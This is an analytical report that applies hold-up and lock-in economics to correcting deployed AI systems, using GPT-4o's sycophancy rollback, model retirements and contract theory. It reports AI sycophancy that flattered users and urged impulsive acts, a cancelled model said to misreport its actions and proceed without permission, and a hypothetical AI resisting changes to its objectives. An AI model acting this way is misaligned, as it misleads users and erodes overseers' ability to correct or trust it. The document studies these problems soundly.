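# Hold-up and lock-in as barriers to correcting deployed AI systems

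## How a deployed AI system is corrected, and who is affected

Companies keep changing AI models after release, sometimes to correct faults such as flattering people or acting without their permission. Corrections can be harder after release because businesses have built software around the model's behaviour and some users have grown attached to its manner. This can lead to what economists call *lock-in* and *hold-up*, either of which can delay or weaken a correction. Lock-in occurs when the expense or difficulty of switching keeps people with a product they would otherwise leave or change. Hold-up occurs when one partner uses the other's sunk investment (money or effort the other cannot recover) to extract better terms.

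Changes to a deployed model can take days or months, as the history of GPT-4o shows. OpenAI put the model into its chatbot, ChatGPT, in May 2024. In April 2025 it released an update, decided within days that the update was faulty, and had restored the earlier version by the 29th. Withdrawing GPT-4o from ChatGPT took from August 2025 to February 2026. During that period OpenAI brought the model back after some paying subscribers asked for it, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged when it announced the final date.

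### The April 2025 rollback

OpenAI updates a model such as GPT-4o by training it further. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers first show the model a broad set of good answers and then run reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the chatbot's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts,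 fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

None of the checks that OpenAI ran before a launch measured whether a model was too agreeable. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, so a model that was too agreeable with ordinary users could pass them. The general evaluations looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users and compares the reactions. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had only an impression and no measurements to support it. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

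*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, cites four employees who say that users in the A/B test preferred this version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, by varunprajan, quotes the passage at length. OpenAI's teams traced the sycophancy to training that had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The sycophancy and the popularity therefore had the same cause, which is awkward for any company that treats usage as a sign of quality.

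OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behavior was a problem. Late that night, to reduce the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's first message. On Monday it began to restore the previous version. The rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The Decoder (2025), citing updates from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that free users got the old version back before paying users.

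Undoing the update met little resistance. The loudest complaints were about the fault itself, and CNN (2025) described users sharing screenshots of the chatbot's over-the-top praise. There was no serious argument about whether it was a fault. As Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out to Fortune (2025), the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy. Outside the A/B test, nobody had used the new version for more than about five days, too short a time to build a product on it or form much of a habit. OpenAI still had the old version, so it did not need to train anything. ChatGPT was also OpenAI's own product, with one default personality for 500 million people a week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*), so OpenAI could make the change for everyone without asking another business to do any work.

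The users' hostility to the update is the part of this case least likely to recur. Users in the A/B tests had liked it, and if OpenAI had left it in place for six months, some daily users would probably have objected to losing it.

The rollback also probably did not remove the whole fault. Before it, Altman had written that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic, in a post quoted in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. OpenAI undid only the latest update, which suggests that the version it restored had some of the same trouble. Adler, posting as sjadler (2025), raised that doubt within days in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*. The *Times* investigation, excerpted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, describes ChatGPT as a "yes-man echo chamber"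 for some people throughout that spring and summer. A less validating default arrived only in August, with GPT-5, and some users found the new model cold and said they had lost a friend. The rollback had reversed a few days' excess, while the August update changed behavior that people had lived with for months.

### Developers, operators, users and third parties

Several groups have a stake in how a deployed AI system is corrected. The developer trains the model and controls its versions. An operator is a business or programmer who builds a product or workflow on the developer's model, usually through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. (OpenAI calls these customers "developers" in its documents.) A user talks to or relies on the finished system. One company can be both developer and operator, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. A correction to ChatGPT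 therefore has to satisfy one fewer party than a correction to a model inside a bank's or hospital's software.

The fourth group is third parties, people whom the system may harm even though they have no contract with anyone who runs it. By the time of the *Times* investigation, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, which survivors bring over someone else's death. Third parties can have the most to gain from a correction, but they have no contractual right to ask for one.

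OpenAI officially ranks the instructions its models should follow. Since September 2025, the order has been Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline, where "Developer" again means the operator. No instruction in a conversation can override a Root rule, so in principle OpenAI can always overrule the businesses and people who use its models. However, the ranking covers only how a model should handle conflicting instructions and doesn't affect what OpenAI could lose by displeasing a customer.

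### The means of correction, from filters to shutdown

Some ways of correcting a model barely affect the people who depend on it. Filters and routing disrupt them least because neither changes the model. A filter checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks those that aren't allowed. A router selects which of several models will answer. In 2025 OpenAI used a router to send the parts of ChatGPT conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for October 2025 report that it then trained GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, to handle such messages equally well and began routing them there. Most conversations were unaffected, but a user in distress could receive an answer from a model other than the one they had picked, and ChatGPT would name the active model only if asked.

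System instructions affect every conversation, but the developer can rewrite them in hours and restore the old wording just as quickly. OpenAI made this kind of change in its Sunday night patch in April 2025, and again in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Instructions cannot remove a disposition that training has put in. The Decoder reported that during the sycophancy episode, Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, said that once a developer has fine-tuned a model to be sycophantic, the behaviour is in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and cannot be switched off.

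To correct a fault in the weights, the developer has to train a new version or go back to an old one, which it can then serve under the name people already use. This is more disruptive, because training to fix one behaviour can shift others, and operators and users get all the changes together. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant this way in May 2026, in both ChatGPT and the API, to make its answers easier to read and less dense with bullet points. The same update removed canvas, a workspace for writing and code, from that model. Faults can also spread through training. eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* describes a case in which reviewers had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about creatures. One optional personality, "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's traffic and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to the rest of the system because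 OpenAI used the model's own responses to train later versions. A developer that rolls back one version of such a model may still find the fault in the next.

A rollback is easiest soon after a new version is deployed. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. The company had meant only to improve the length of the model's responses.

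Of the ways to correct a deployed AI system, shutdown disrupts people most. OpenAI's *Deprecations* distinguishes between deprecation, when the company announces that it will withdraw a model, and shutdown (also called retirement), when the model stops being available. Operators can use the time between the two dates to move to another model. For OpenAI's main models, this period is at least six months unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, users' existing conversations continued on a successor. Operators, however, are not moved to a successor by default. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* warns that requests to a retired model fail, so an operator's product breaks if they have not switched models by the retirement date.

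### Why a snapshot keeps out fixes as well as faults

Whether a correction reaches an operator depends on the name the operator's software uses to request a model. A snapshot is a fixed version, often with a date in its name, that an operator can keep requesting until the developer shuts it down. An alias is a name that points to whichever version the developer chooses, usually the newest. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to offer both for each release. For example, "claude-sonnet-4-5" was an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model. Anthropic's *Models overview* said that aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release, and recommended that operators use specific versions in finished products.

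Snapshots are useful because a model can improve on average and still get worse at some users' tasks. OpenAI gave this reason in 2023, in a passage reproduced in the thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model* on its forum. The company said that most metrics had improved but performance on some tasks might get worse, so customers could pin a version. Researchers also want snapshots so that the model behind their published results stays the same. A user asked for a dated version of GPT-5 for this reason in *Feature Request*, another forum thread.

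Pinning an earlier snapshot would have protected an operator from an update like that of April 2025, but it also keeps out repairs. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says the company will not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, and will release any updated version under a new name. If a snapshot has a fault, every operator who pinned it keeps the fault until they change the name in their own code. Some may not realise this. Anthropic has left the date out of its model names since the 4.6 generation, and the company says it is a common misconception that "claude-sonnet-4-6" leads to the latest version. An operator who believes that it does could wait indefinitely for a fix.

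A developer that offers a model as a fixed snapshot cannot correct that snapshot's weights in place. It can still change the software around the model. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to change its router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, and warns that this occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. The developer can also shut the snapshot down. To remove a fault from the weights without a shutdown, it has to persuade each operator to move to a different model.

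### Retirement and correction are different things

Most of the public evidence about resistance to change concerns retirements, and developers retire many models for reasons unrelated to any fault. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new releases. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it would drop o3 and GPT-4.5, which had limited usage, from ChatGPT so that it could "better serve" its newest models. It also retired GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and the company wanted to concentrate on the models that most people use. Both companies introduce their lists of retirements by mentioning "safer and more capable" successors, but that phrase describes the replacements and does not identify a defect in the retired models.

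When people protest against a retirement, they are defending a product that, as far as they have been told, works. In the latest example, from November 2026, OpenAI set a date for retiring GPT-5.6. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that users called the news painful and the replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. The same people might readily accept a correction if the developer explained the harm, particularly since a correction leaves most of the model in place, but they might fight harder if the fault was what they liked about the model. The record of retirements shows that users and operators can make a change harder, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they would do so over a safety fault. GPT-4o is harder to classify, because OpenAI gave ordinary commercial reasons for withdrawing a model that had also been too ready to agree with people.

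How hard it is to correct a fault depends a good deal on when the developer finds it. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due the following month. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI lost a product launch, but no operator had built anything on the model and no user had come to prefer it, so nobody outside the company had a reason to object or a way to make the decision more expensive. In August 2025 some GPT-4o subscribers had both a reason and a way, and that model stayed for another six months. Correcting a system already in use therefore raises the questions of who can make a change costly and who bears the loss.

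## The hold-up problem in economics

Hold-up typically begins after one business has spent money on something useful mainly to a single partner, such as a factory beside that partner's plant. Once the factory is built, the partner can demand better terms because the owner would earn much less using it with anyone else. A business that expects this may invest less, or not at all, so the risk of hold-up can do damage even if nobody makes a threat.

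### Quasi-rents and the loss of alternatives

The leverage comes from a *quasi-rent*, the part of an investment's value that its owner would lose if the relationship ended. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explained the idea with a printing press. Its owner installs it for a publisher and charges $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and $4,000 a day to pay off, so the owner just breaks even. The press would be worth only $1,000 a day elsewhere. The quasi-rent is therefore $5,500 − $1,500 − $1,000, or $3,000 a day.

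How much of this the publisher can take depends on who else wants the press. If a second publisher would pay $3,500 to use it where it stands, the first can push the price down by almost $2,000 before the owner does better by switching customers. If there is no second publisher, the owner could lose the whole $3,000. The owner would lose money at these lower prices but should still keep the press running, because moving it would recover only a fraction of its cost.

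The press owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper that misses a day's edition loses a great deal, so the owner might allege breakdowns or high maintenance costs and ask for more than $5,500. Even an illegal threat to remove the press can work, since the newspaper would suffer long before a court could help. Klein and his co-authors thought this explained why newspapers generally owned their presses while book publishers did not. Publishers plan books well ahead and can use a press anywhere in the country. Magazines, which fall between the two, tended to sign long-term contracts with outside printers.

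Hold-up can occur even if neither side has a monopoly at the outset. Before the press is installed, many publishers and press owners could deal with one another, and competition limits what each can demand. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) describes how bidding among many parties gives way to exchange between a few, both during the contract and at renewal. In UBS's *Oliver Williamson*, the economist Oliver Hart illustrates this "fundamental transformation" with a coal mine. Any of the country's power companies could build a plant beside the mine. Once one has built there, it would have to pay to ship coal in from anywhere else, and the other companies are no longer competing with it.

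Williamson's list of specific investments includes brand names, capacity that a supplier adds for one customer, and human skills, as well as machines and sites. People often acquire such skills by doing the work, so a business can become dependent on a partner without deciding to invest in the relationship. Dependence need not lead to conflict. In Williamson's account, most people do what they say they will most of the time. Conflict becomes a risk when something happens that the contract did not cover and the stakes are high enough to tempt one side to stop cooperating.

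### A worked example

Suppose an investment costs 70. It will be worth 100 if the investor and its partner keep working together, and 20 if the investor has to use it elsewhere. A party's *outside option* is what it gets if bargaining fails and it leaves. Here the investor's outside option is 20 and the partner's is 0. The two cannot agree in advance how to divide the 100, so they bargain after the investor has spent the money.

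By then the 70 has been spent and doesn't affect the talks. The parties have 100 between them if they agree and 20 if they part, so the surplus from agreeing is 80. An equal split of that surplus gives the investor 20 + 40 = 60 and the partner 40. Because the partner's bargaining position is so strong, the investor would lose 10, and it declines to invest. The parties miss a joint gain of 30, and the partner doesn't get the 40 it would have received.

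The investor would break even if its outside option were 40 instead of 20, since it would then receive 40 plus half of the surplus of 60. With an outside option of 20, it would break even if it got five-eighths of the surplus instead of half. An upfront payment from the partner may not help. If the partner hands over 15 and no court can check whether the investor has spent the 70, the investor does best to keep the 15 and invest nothing.

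Most investments are a matter of degree. Let i be the amount invested, v(i) its value inside the relationship and w(i) its value outside. From the standpoint of both parties together, the investor should keep spending until one more unit of spending adds exactly one unit of value. The efficient investment therefore satisfies

v'(i) = 1,

where v'(i) is the extra value from the last unit. The investor, however, looks at its own return, which is its outside option plus half the surplus, minus the cost:

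w(i) + [v(i) − w(i)]/2 − i.

It stops investing where

(v'(i) + w'(i))/2 = 1.

Grossman and Hart (1986) use this half-and-half weighting in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*. They stress that the outside option distorts the investment even though the parties always reach agreement and never use it.

If extra investment adds nothing to the outside option, w'(i) is 0 and the investor stops where v'(i) = 2. At that point, another unit of spending would still create two units of value, but the partner would take one of them. Suppose, for example, that v(i) = 20√i:

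| Value outside the relationship, w(i) | Amount invested | Value inside | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20√i (as good as inside) | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 10√i (half as good) | 56.25 | 150 | 93.75 |
| 0 (useless elsewhere) | 25 | 100 | 75 |

Investors spend less when an investment is more specific to one partner, and they also have a reason to spend on the wrong things. Moore, in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, says that the parties have an incentive "to feather our own nests" by improving their outside options. Klein and his co-authors expected businesses to choose less specialised equipment for this reason, and to pay for standby facilities and larger inventories that they would not otherwise need.

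The exact results depend on how the parties bargain. Moore acknowledges that David de Meza and Ben Lockwood showed in 1998 that the theory's predictions can change radically under a different bargaining rule, in which an outside option matters only if it is better than the share a party would get anyway. The investor in the example would receive half of 100, or 50, whether its outside option was 20 or 40, so improving that option would no longer persuade it to invest.

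### Incomplete contracts and control

A binding promise to pay the investor 75 would solve the problem in the example, leaving the investor a profit of 5 and the partner 25. Grossman and Hart argue that the parties might not make such a promise because their contract is incomplete, meaning that it does not say what should happen in every situation that may arise. In one of Grossman and Hart's examples, a power plant that buys coal from a mine installs a boiler that works badly with impure coal. Coal can contain many impurities, and listing what to do about each of them in advance would be too expensive. Once it becomes clear that the trouble is ash, the plant and the mine can easily negotiate about it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield later applied the idea of incomplete contracts to AI.

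Until the parties agree on a matter their contract leaves open, someone has to decide it. Grossman and Hart define ownership of an asset as *residual control*, the right to make every decision about it that the contract has not given to someone else. A power plant that owns the coal mine can order the miners to dig where the coal has less ash, while a mine that owns the plant can have the boiler modified to burn the coal the mine already produces. If a publisher wants an extra print run that the contract does not mention, the owner of the press can refuse.

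In Grossman and Hart's model, renegotiation costs nothing, so the parties always reach the most efficient decision, whoever has control. Control affects how they divide the gains, and therefore how much each invests beforehand. Giving one party control strengthens its incentive to invest and weakens the other's. Moore credits Bengt Holmström with comparing assets to bargaining chips, because two people cannot hold the same chip. Control should go to the party whose investment matters more and whose returns depend more on the decisions in question.

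Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, defined ownership as the power to keep others from using an asset. In their main example, a chef on a yacht can learn, at a cost of 100, a cuisine that is worth 240 to the tycoon who charters the boat and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. A three-way split gives the chef 80, which is too little to justify learning the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced, so the chef has to bargain only with the tycoon. The chef then receives 120 and learns the cuisine.

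Suppose the skipper can also spend 100 learning the history of the local islands, which would add another 240. If the chef owned the yacht, the skipper would share that gain with two people and so would not invest. Both the chef and the skipper invest only if the tycoon owns the yacht. The tycoon has made no investment, but neither of them can earn anything without the tycoon's agreement, so it is best not to give a second person the power to refuse by making them an owner.

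Costless renegotiation is a strong assumption. Moore thinks that, in practice, inefficient decisions after the investment matter even more than inefficient investment. He prefers an earlier Grossman and Hart model in which a buyer and a seller cannot renegotiate. If both must consent to a trade at the agreed price, they miss some worthwhile trades. If one of them can insist on trading, that party will sometimes force a trade that harms the other more than it benefits the party insisting. Which arrangement is better depends on the size and frequency of the two kinds of mistake.

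### Switching costs and lock-in

Hold-up theory usually concerns two parties who negotiate. A company with millions of customers is more likely to set a price for all of them, but those customers can be just as locked in by *switching costs*, the costs of moving from one product, version or supplier to another.

According to Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, lock-in gives sellers lucrative market power after the sale, so they compete for it beforehand with introductory offers and price wars. Suppose several sellers can each supply a product for 50 a year, and a customer who has used one seller's product for a year must spend 20 to switch. In the second and final year, the seller can charge up to 70, because switching to a rival would also cost the customer 70. Each customer is therefore worth an extra 20 in the second year, and competition to win customers pushes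 the first-year price down to 30.

Over the two years, the customer in this example pays 100, the same as it would have paid without switching costs. High prices for captive customers therefore do not prove that they have lost overall. The greater harm may be that they stay with a supplier that is no longer the best. If a rival's product becomes worth 15 more to the customer in the second year, but switching costs 20, the customer will stay even if both sellers charge 50. This kind of lock-in can happen without any threat or negotiation, and without the seller intending it.

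Sellers can, however, increase switching costs by making their products incompatible with their rivals'. Farrell and Klemperer argue that sellers probably do this too often, because incompatibility is often more profitable even when it is inefficient, especially for dominant firms. They therefore favour public policy that encourages compatibility.

### The Fisher Body dispute

The most famous example of hold-up comes from the American car industry. Around 1919, carmakers were moving from open, largely wooden bodies to closed metal ones, which required specialised stamping machines. In 1919, General Motors signed a ten-year contract to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher Body. Klein and his co-authors argue that this exclusive-dealing clause protected Fisher, because without it General Motors could have waited until Fisher had bought the machines and then threatened to take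 its business elsewhere.

The clause also left General Motors dependent on Fisher, so the contract limited the price to Fisher's costs plus 17.6 per cent. Fisher had to cover interest on capital out of the 17.6 per cent. Demand for closed bodies then grew rapidly, and by 1924 more than 65 per cent of General Motors' cars had them. Fisher was producing many more bodies for each dollar of capital, but the percentage stayed the same, and General Motors thought it was paying too much. It also complained that Fisher refused to put its plants next to General Motors' assembly plants. General Motors began negotiating for the rest of Fisher's shares in 1924 and completed the merger in 1926.

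Part of this account rests on testimony that Alfred Sloan, the former head of General Motors, gave in an antitrust case in 1952 and 1953. The government was trying to show that General Motors had acquired Fisher to make Fisher buy glass from DuPont, so Sloan had a reason to emphasise other motives. He was also recalling events from more than 25 years earlier. General Motors had owned 60 per cent of Fisher since 1919, which makes it a less obvious victim of hold-up. Klein and his co-authors mention the stake in a footnote and reply that the Fisher brothers had kept control of their company.

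Ronald Coase rejected the story. His 1937 article *The Nature of the Firm* had asked why companies make some things themselves and buy others. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, described the work on hold-up as an extension of that article, but Coase disagreed. In *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000), he argued that Fisher had not held up General Motors and had in fact located its body plants close to the carmaker's own. Klein continued to defend the hold-up interpretation in articles published in 2000 and 2007.

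The case is poor evidence that hold-up leads to mergers because so much of it is disputed, but it still illustrates well how a clause that protects one party can expose the other. Williamson cites a count of more than 800 empirical tests of transaction cost economics by 2006, which broadly supported the theory. That record is substantial, but it covers the theory as a whole rather than hold-up alone. A finding that companies tend to own their most specialised assets also does not show how often independent suppliers would have exploited those companies.

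### Whether a better contract could prevent hold-up

Other critics have questioned the theory's logic because it assumes that the parties cannot describe future events well enough to put them in a contract, yet can calculate what their investments will be worth. Grossman and Hart anticipated this objection in a footnote. They argued that a manager might know roughly how much an investment will yield without knowing which of many possible machines or services it will require, and that writing out the right decision for every case would cost too much.

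Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that this need not prevent an efficient contract. If the parties can foresee the possible payoffs, they can agree on the payoffs first and fill in the physical details once they learn them. The contract would have each party report what has happened, with penalties that make honest reporting each party's best choice. In the worked example, such a contract could guarantee the investor 75 for a result worth 100 without describing that result beforehand.

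Hart and Moore replied in the same year that the solution fails if the parties can renegotiate. A penalty that hurts both sides will not deter either of them if they can cancel the contract before it applies. They had reached a related conclusion about the price of a trade in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988). A contract can include a mechanism for revising its terms, but the parties' freedom to replace the contract places "severe limitations" on what the mechanism can do.

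The debate is unresolved. Moore concedes that, after 25 years, economists still had no watertight theory of why contracts are incomplete. Maskin and Tirole's argument shows that unpredictability alone is not enough to cause hold-up. Hold-up also requires a practical obstacle, such as the cost of drafting and enforcing the contract or the parties' inability to commit to it.

### The classical remedies

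The remedy economists have studied most is integration, in which one company owns both sides of the relationship. In the worked example, a single owner would spend 70 to get 100 and would have nobody to bargain with. But somebody still has to manage the investment, and a manager who has lost control may put in less effort. The owner could promise to leave the manager alone except when intervening would benefit the whole company. Williamson points out that this promise is hard to enforce, partly because the owner controls the accounts and can shift profits to itself.

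A long-term contract can fix the terms before anyone invests, if the parties can describe what they want and enforce it at a reasonable cost. Klein and his co-authors illustrate the difficulty of enforcement with Westinghouse, which cancelled its contracts to supply uranium. Almost three years later, the lawsuits were still unresolved, and the customers that had settled had accepted much less than the contracts entitled them to. Parties can reduce enforcement costs by agreeing to arbitration or posting a bond that they lose if they break the agreement.

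Under an option contract, one party decides whether to trade at a price set in advance. If the investor in the example had the right to deliver the finished result for 75, the partner could not bargain the price down to 60. Georg Nöldeke and Klaus Schmidt showed in 1995 that a simple option can eliminate underinvestment, as long as a court can tell whether the seller delivered. A court may also need to judge quality, since an investor who could collect 75 for something worthless would have no reason to spend the 70.

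Reputation can enforce a promise without a court. Suppose the partner has promised to pay 75 but could get away with paying 60. Breaking the promise would gain it 15 once but lose it 25 on every later deal that the investor refused to make. Klein and his co-authors state the general condition that the present value of future business must exceed the one-time gain from cheating. The arrangement is fragile when the relationship is about to end, because there is no more business to lose. A company that deals with many partners, or that hopes to sell its brand name, has more reason to keep its promises until the end.

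The parties can also reduce the amount at stake. Williamson notes that a supplier can make a product less specific to one customer, although it may then perform less well. The parties can also divide control differently without merging, by giving one of them the right to make particular decisions or ownership of a particular asset. Tastee-Freez, an ice-cream chain, required its franchisees to buy all their equipment except a patented feeder, which it rented out for a dollar a month. The machines had little resale value without the feeder, so a franchisee who let quality slip risked losing most of what it had paid for them. Tastee-Freez could also use the arrangement to exploit its franchisees, and its need to keep selling franchises was the main restraint.

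## Who can hold up whom when an AI system needs correcting

Designers of an AI system must specify what they want from it before they know every situation it will meet. People who write contracts have the same difficulty. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the economics of contracts to the *reward function*, the rule that scores a system's actions during training. OpenAI, for example, once rewarded a system for points scored in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to spin in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

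### Misspecified objectives as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found that each of the usual reasons contracts are incomplete has a counterpart in AI. Designers overlook a side effect, decide that more engineering would cost too much, or want something that nobody yet knows how to make a system learn. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that faulty objectives are routine and largely unavoidable, and that designers should plan for them.

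Parties to a contract sometimes leave a matter open on purpose because they expect to learn more and renegotiate later. The AI equivalent is "planned iteration on rewards". A developer follows such a plan when it releases a model intending to retrain it once faults appear, and the plan works only if retraining is still affordable by then.

The original contract affects how much a party must pay to renegotiate. Suppose a builder has agreed to install a gas boiler and expects a profit of 10. The client then asks for a heat pump, on which the builder would make only 4. The builder can insist on the original job, so the client has to offer at least 6 more. If the contract had let the client change the specification for a fee of 2, the client would have paid 2 instead.

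Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied this reasoning to AI systems that might one day resist changes to their objectives. Such a system would evaluate a new objective by the standard of its old one, so its designers might have to ensure that it was "bought out", meaning that it had sufficient reason under the old objective to accept the new one. It might also act in advance to make itself harder to change. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore advised designers to choose the first reward function with later changes in mind. They thought a system that treats its objective as an estimate might help, since it would have a reason to value human correction. They acknowledged that this part of their analysis was speculative.

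Later researchers have done little to develop the idea. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) describes incomplete contracting as underexplored for language models, and *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls the 2018 work mostly a conceptual framework.

The point about original terms also applies to the people around an AI system, and there it needs no speculation. They too compare a change with what they have now, and what the developer promised at release affects what they can demand. Suppose one operator was promised that its snapshot would stay available for a year, and another was warned that the model might change in any week. If a serious fault appears in the third month, the developer has to compensate the first operator, persuade it to move, or break the promise. The second operator has probably built its product to cope with changes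 and has little to bargain with.

### Why operators and users are usually the exposed investors

In the textbook case of hold-up, both sides have to agree to new terms, but an AI developer can usually change its model without anyone's consent because it has what Grossman and Hart called residual control. Operators and users, who have invested in something that another company controls, are therefore the most exposed to hold-up.

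Xie (2026), in *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, modelled businesses that build AI agents on someone else's platform, which Xie calls developers and this report calls operators. A business with a purchasing agent might connect it to suppliers, write routines for unusual orders and build up a record of completed tasks. The platform can then raise its fees, send the agent less work, restrict the agent's access to data or favour its own agent.

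In the simplest version of the model, the platform leaves the business with only what it could earn elsewhere, so the business underinvests, as is usual with hold-up. If the work would earn half as much elsewhere, the business builds half as much. The platform loses too, because agents often depend on one another. For example, a payment agent may earn little itself but let several other agents complete a purchase.

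Operators can also become dependent on a developer as they learn to use its model. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, point out that a business running a product on one model learns that model's strengths, its typical failures and the best ways to adapt it. This knowledge makes the next model from the same family cheaper to adopt but is less useful with a rival's. In their analysis, a developer may keep its fee low at first so that the business gains enough of this experience to stay.

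A promise never to change the model would protect these investments but also prevent corrections. Xie similarly argues that platforms cannot sensibly freeze all their terms, because a tool may become unsafe or a version of an agent may fail. Xie instead proposes letting businesses take their configurations and performance records to another platform. This would improve an operator's outside option without letting it veto repairs.

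The developer has less control over a fixed snapshot, because an operator that has pinned one can keep using a faulty version by not updating. The developer could shut the snapshot down, but that would also hurt operators whose products were working well.

### How the exposed parties regain leverage

Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* describes two ways of responding to an unsatisfactory company or other organisation. *Exit* means leaving, and *voice* means trying to get the organisation to change. An operator exits by moving to another developer's model, and uses voice by complaining to its account manager. A user can use voice by joining a public protest.

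In a later essay on the same theme, Hirschman wrote that he had assumed exit generally required nothing of people without loyalty to the organisation, while voice took time, effort and perhaps money. Lock-in can reverse that comparison. An operator that would need months to rebuild its product, or a user who believes no other chatbot could replace the one they know, may find complaining much easier than leaving.

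The campaign to keep GPT-4o fits this pattern. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 posts from nine days in August 2025. Many users saw the model's character as inseparable from OpenAI's service and could not imagine recreating it elsewhere, so Lai argues that they could respond only by speaking out ("voice"). Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also made claims about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. This is only a correlation, and the posts came from just 381 accounts.

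Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, found something similar over a longer period. Of 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, only 2.32% were mainly about alternatives or how to move to them. That figure probably understates how many users left, since those who had happily switched had little reason to keep posting under the campaign's hashtag.

Voice is much weaker when one person uses it alone. One participant in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), an interview study of people with AI companions, had filed a formal disability-rights complaint against OpenAI and said the company had ignored it for more than a month. After the August 2025 protest, by contrast, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days.

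| Party | Sunk investment | Outside option | Means of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training costs, and the customers and reputation it has won with the model | Change or withdraw the model anyway and lose some customers | Control of versions, prices and shutdown dates |
| Operator | Integrations, prompts, tests and knowledge of one model's behaviour | Adapt the product to another model | Moving its business, staying on an old snapshot, contract claims |
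| User | Habits, saved conversations and, for some, attachment | Start again with another product | Cancelling, public protest, lawsuits |
| Third party | Usually none in the system | Usually none, since they cannot leave a service they don't use | Lawsuits, publicity, complaints to regulators |
| Regulator | Its rules and its experience of enforcing them | Impose a decision within its legal powers | Investigations, fines, orders to change or withdraw a system |

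The developer's apparent freedom to act alone therefore depends on how much it could lose by doing so. It could ignore a hundred cancellations, but perhaps not the loss of an operator that provides a tenth of its revenue.

Lawsuits and regulation can encourage a developer to correct a model or discourage it from doing so. A court might make the developer pay for harm caused by a fault, which gives it a reason to correct the model. It might also make the developer pay for breaking a promise to keep the model available, which gives it a reason to leave the model in place. Regulation can also take the decision away from the developer. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) examines the loss of companion services during a change in China's AI regulation. Users had to work out which changes the government required and which the companies had chosen, because protesting against a company can achieve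 little if it is following an order.

### When a correction is worth making

A correction is worth making, for everyone taken together, if the harm it prevents is greater than its full cost. Let H be the harm prevented, E the developer's engineering cost, c the cost of adapting each integration and N the number of integrations. The correction is worthwhile if

H > E + cN.

In an illustrative case, a fix would prevent $12 million in harm and cost $1 million in engineering, plus $5,000 for each integration that operators have to test and repair. The full cost would be $1.5 million with 100 integrations and $11 million with 2,000, both less than the $12 million in harm.

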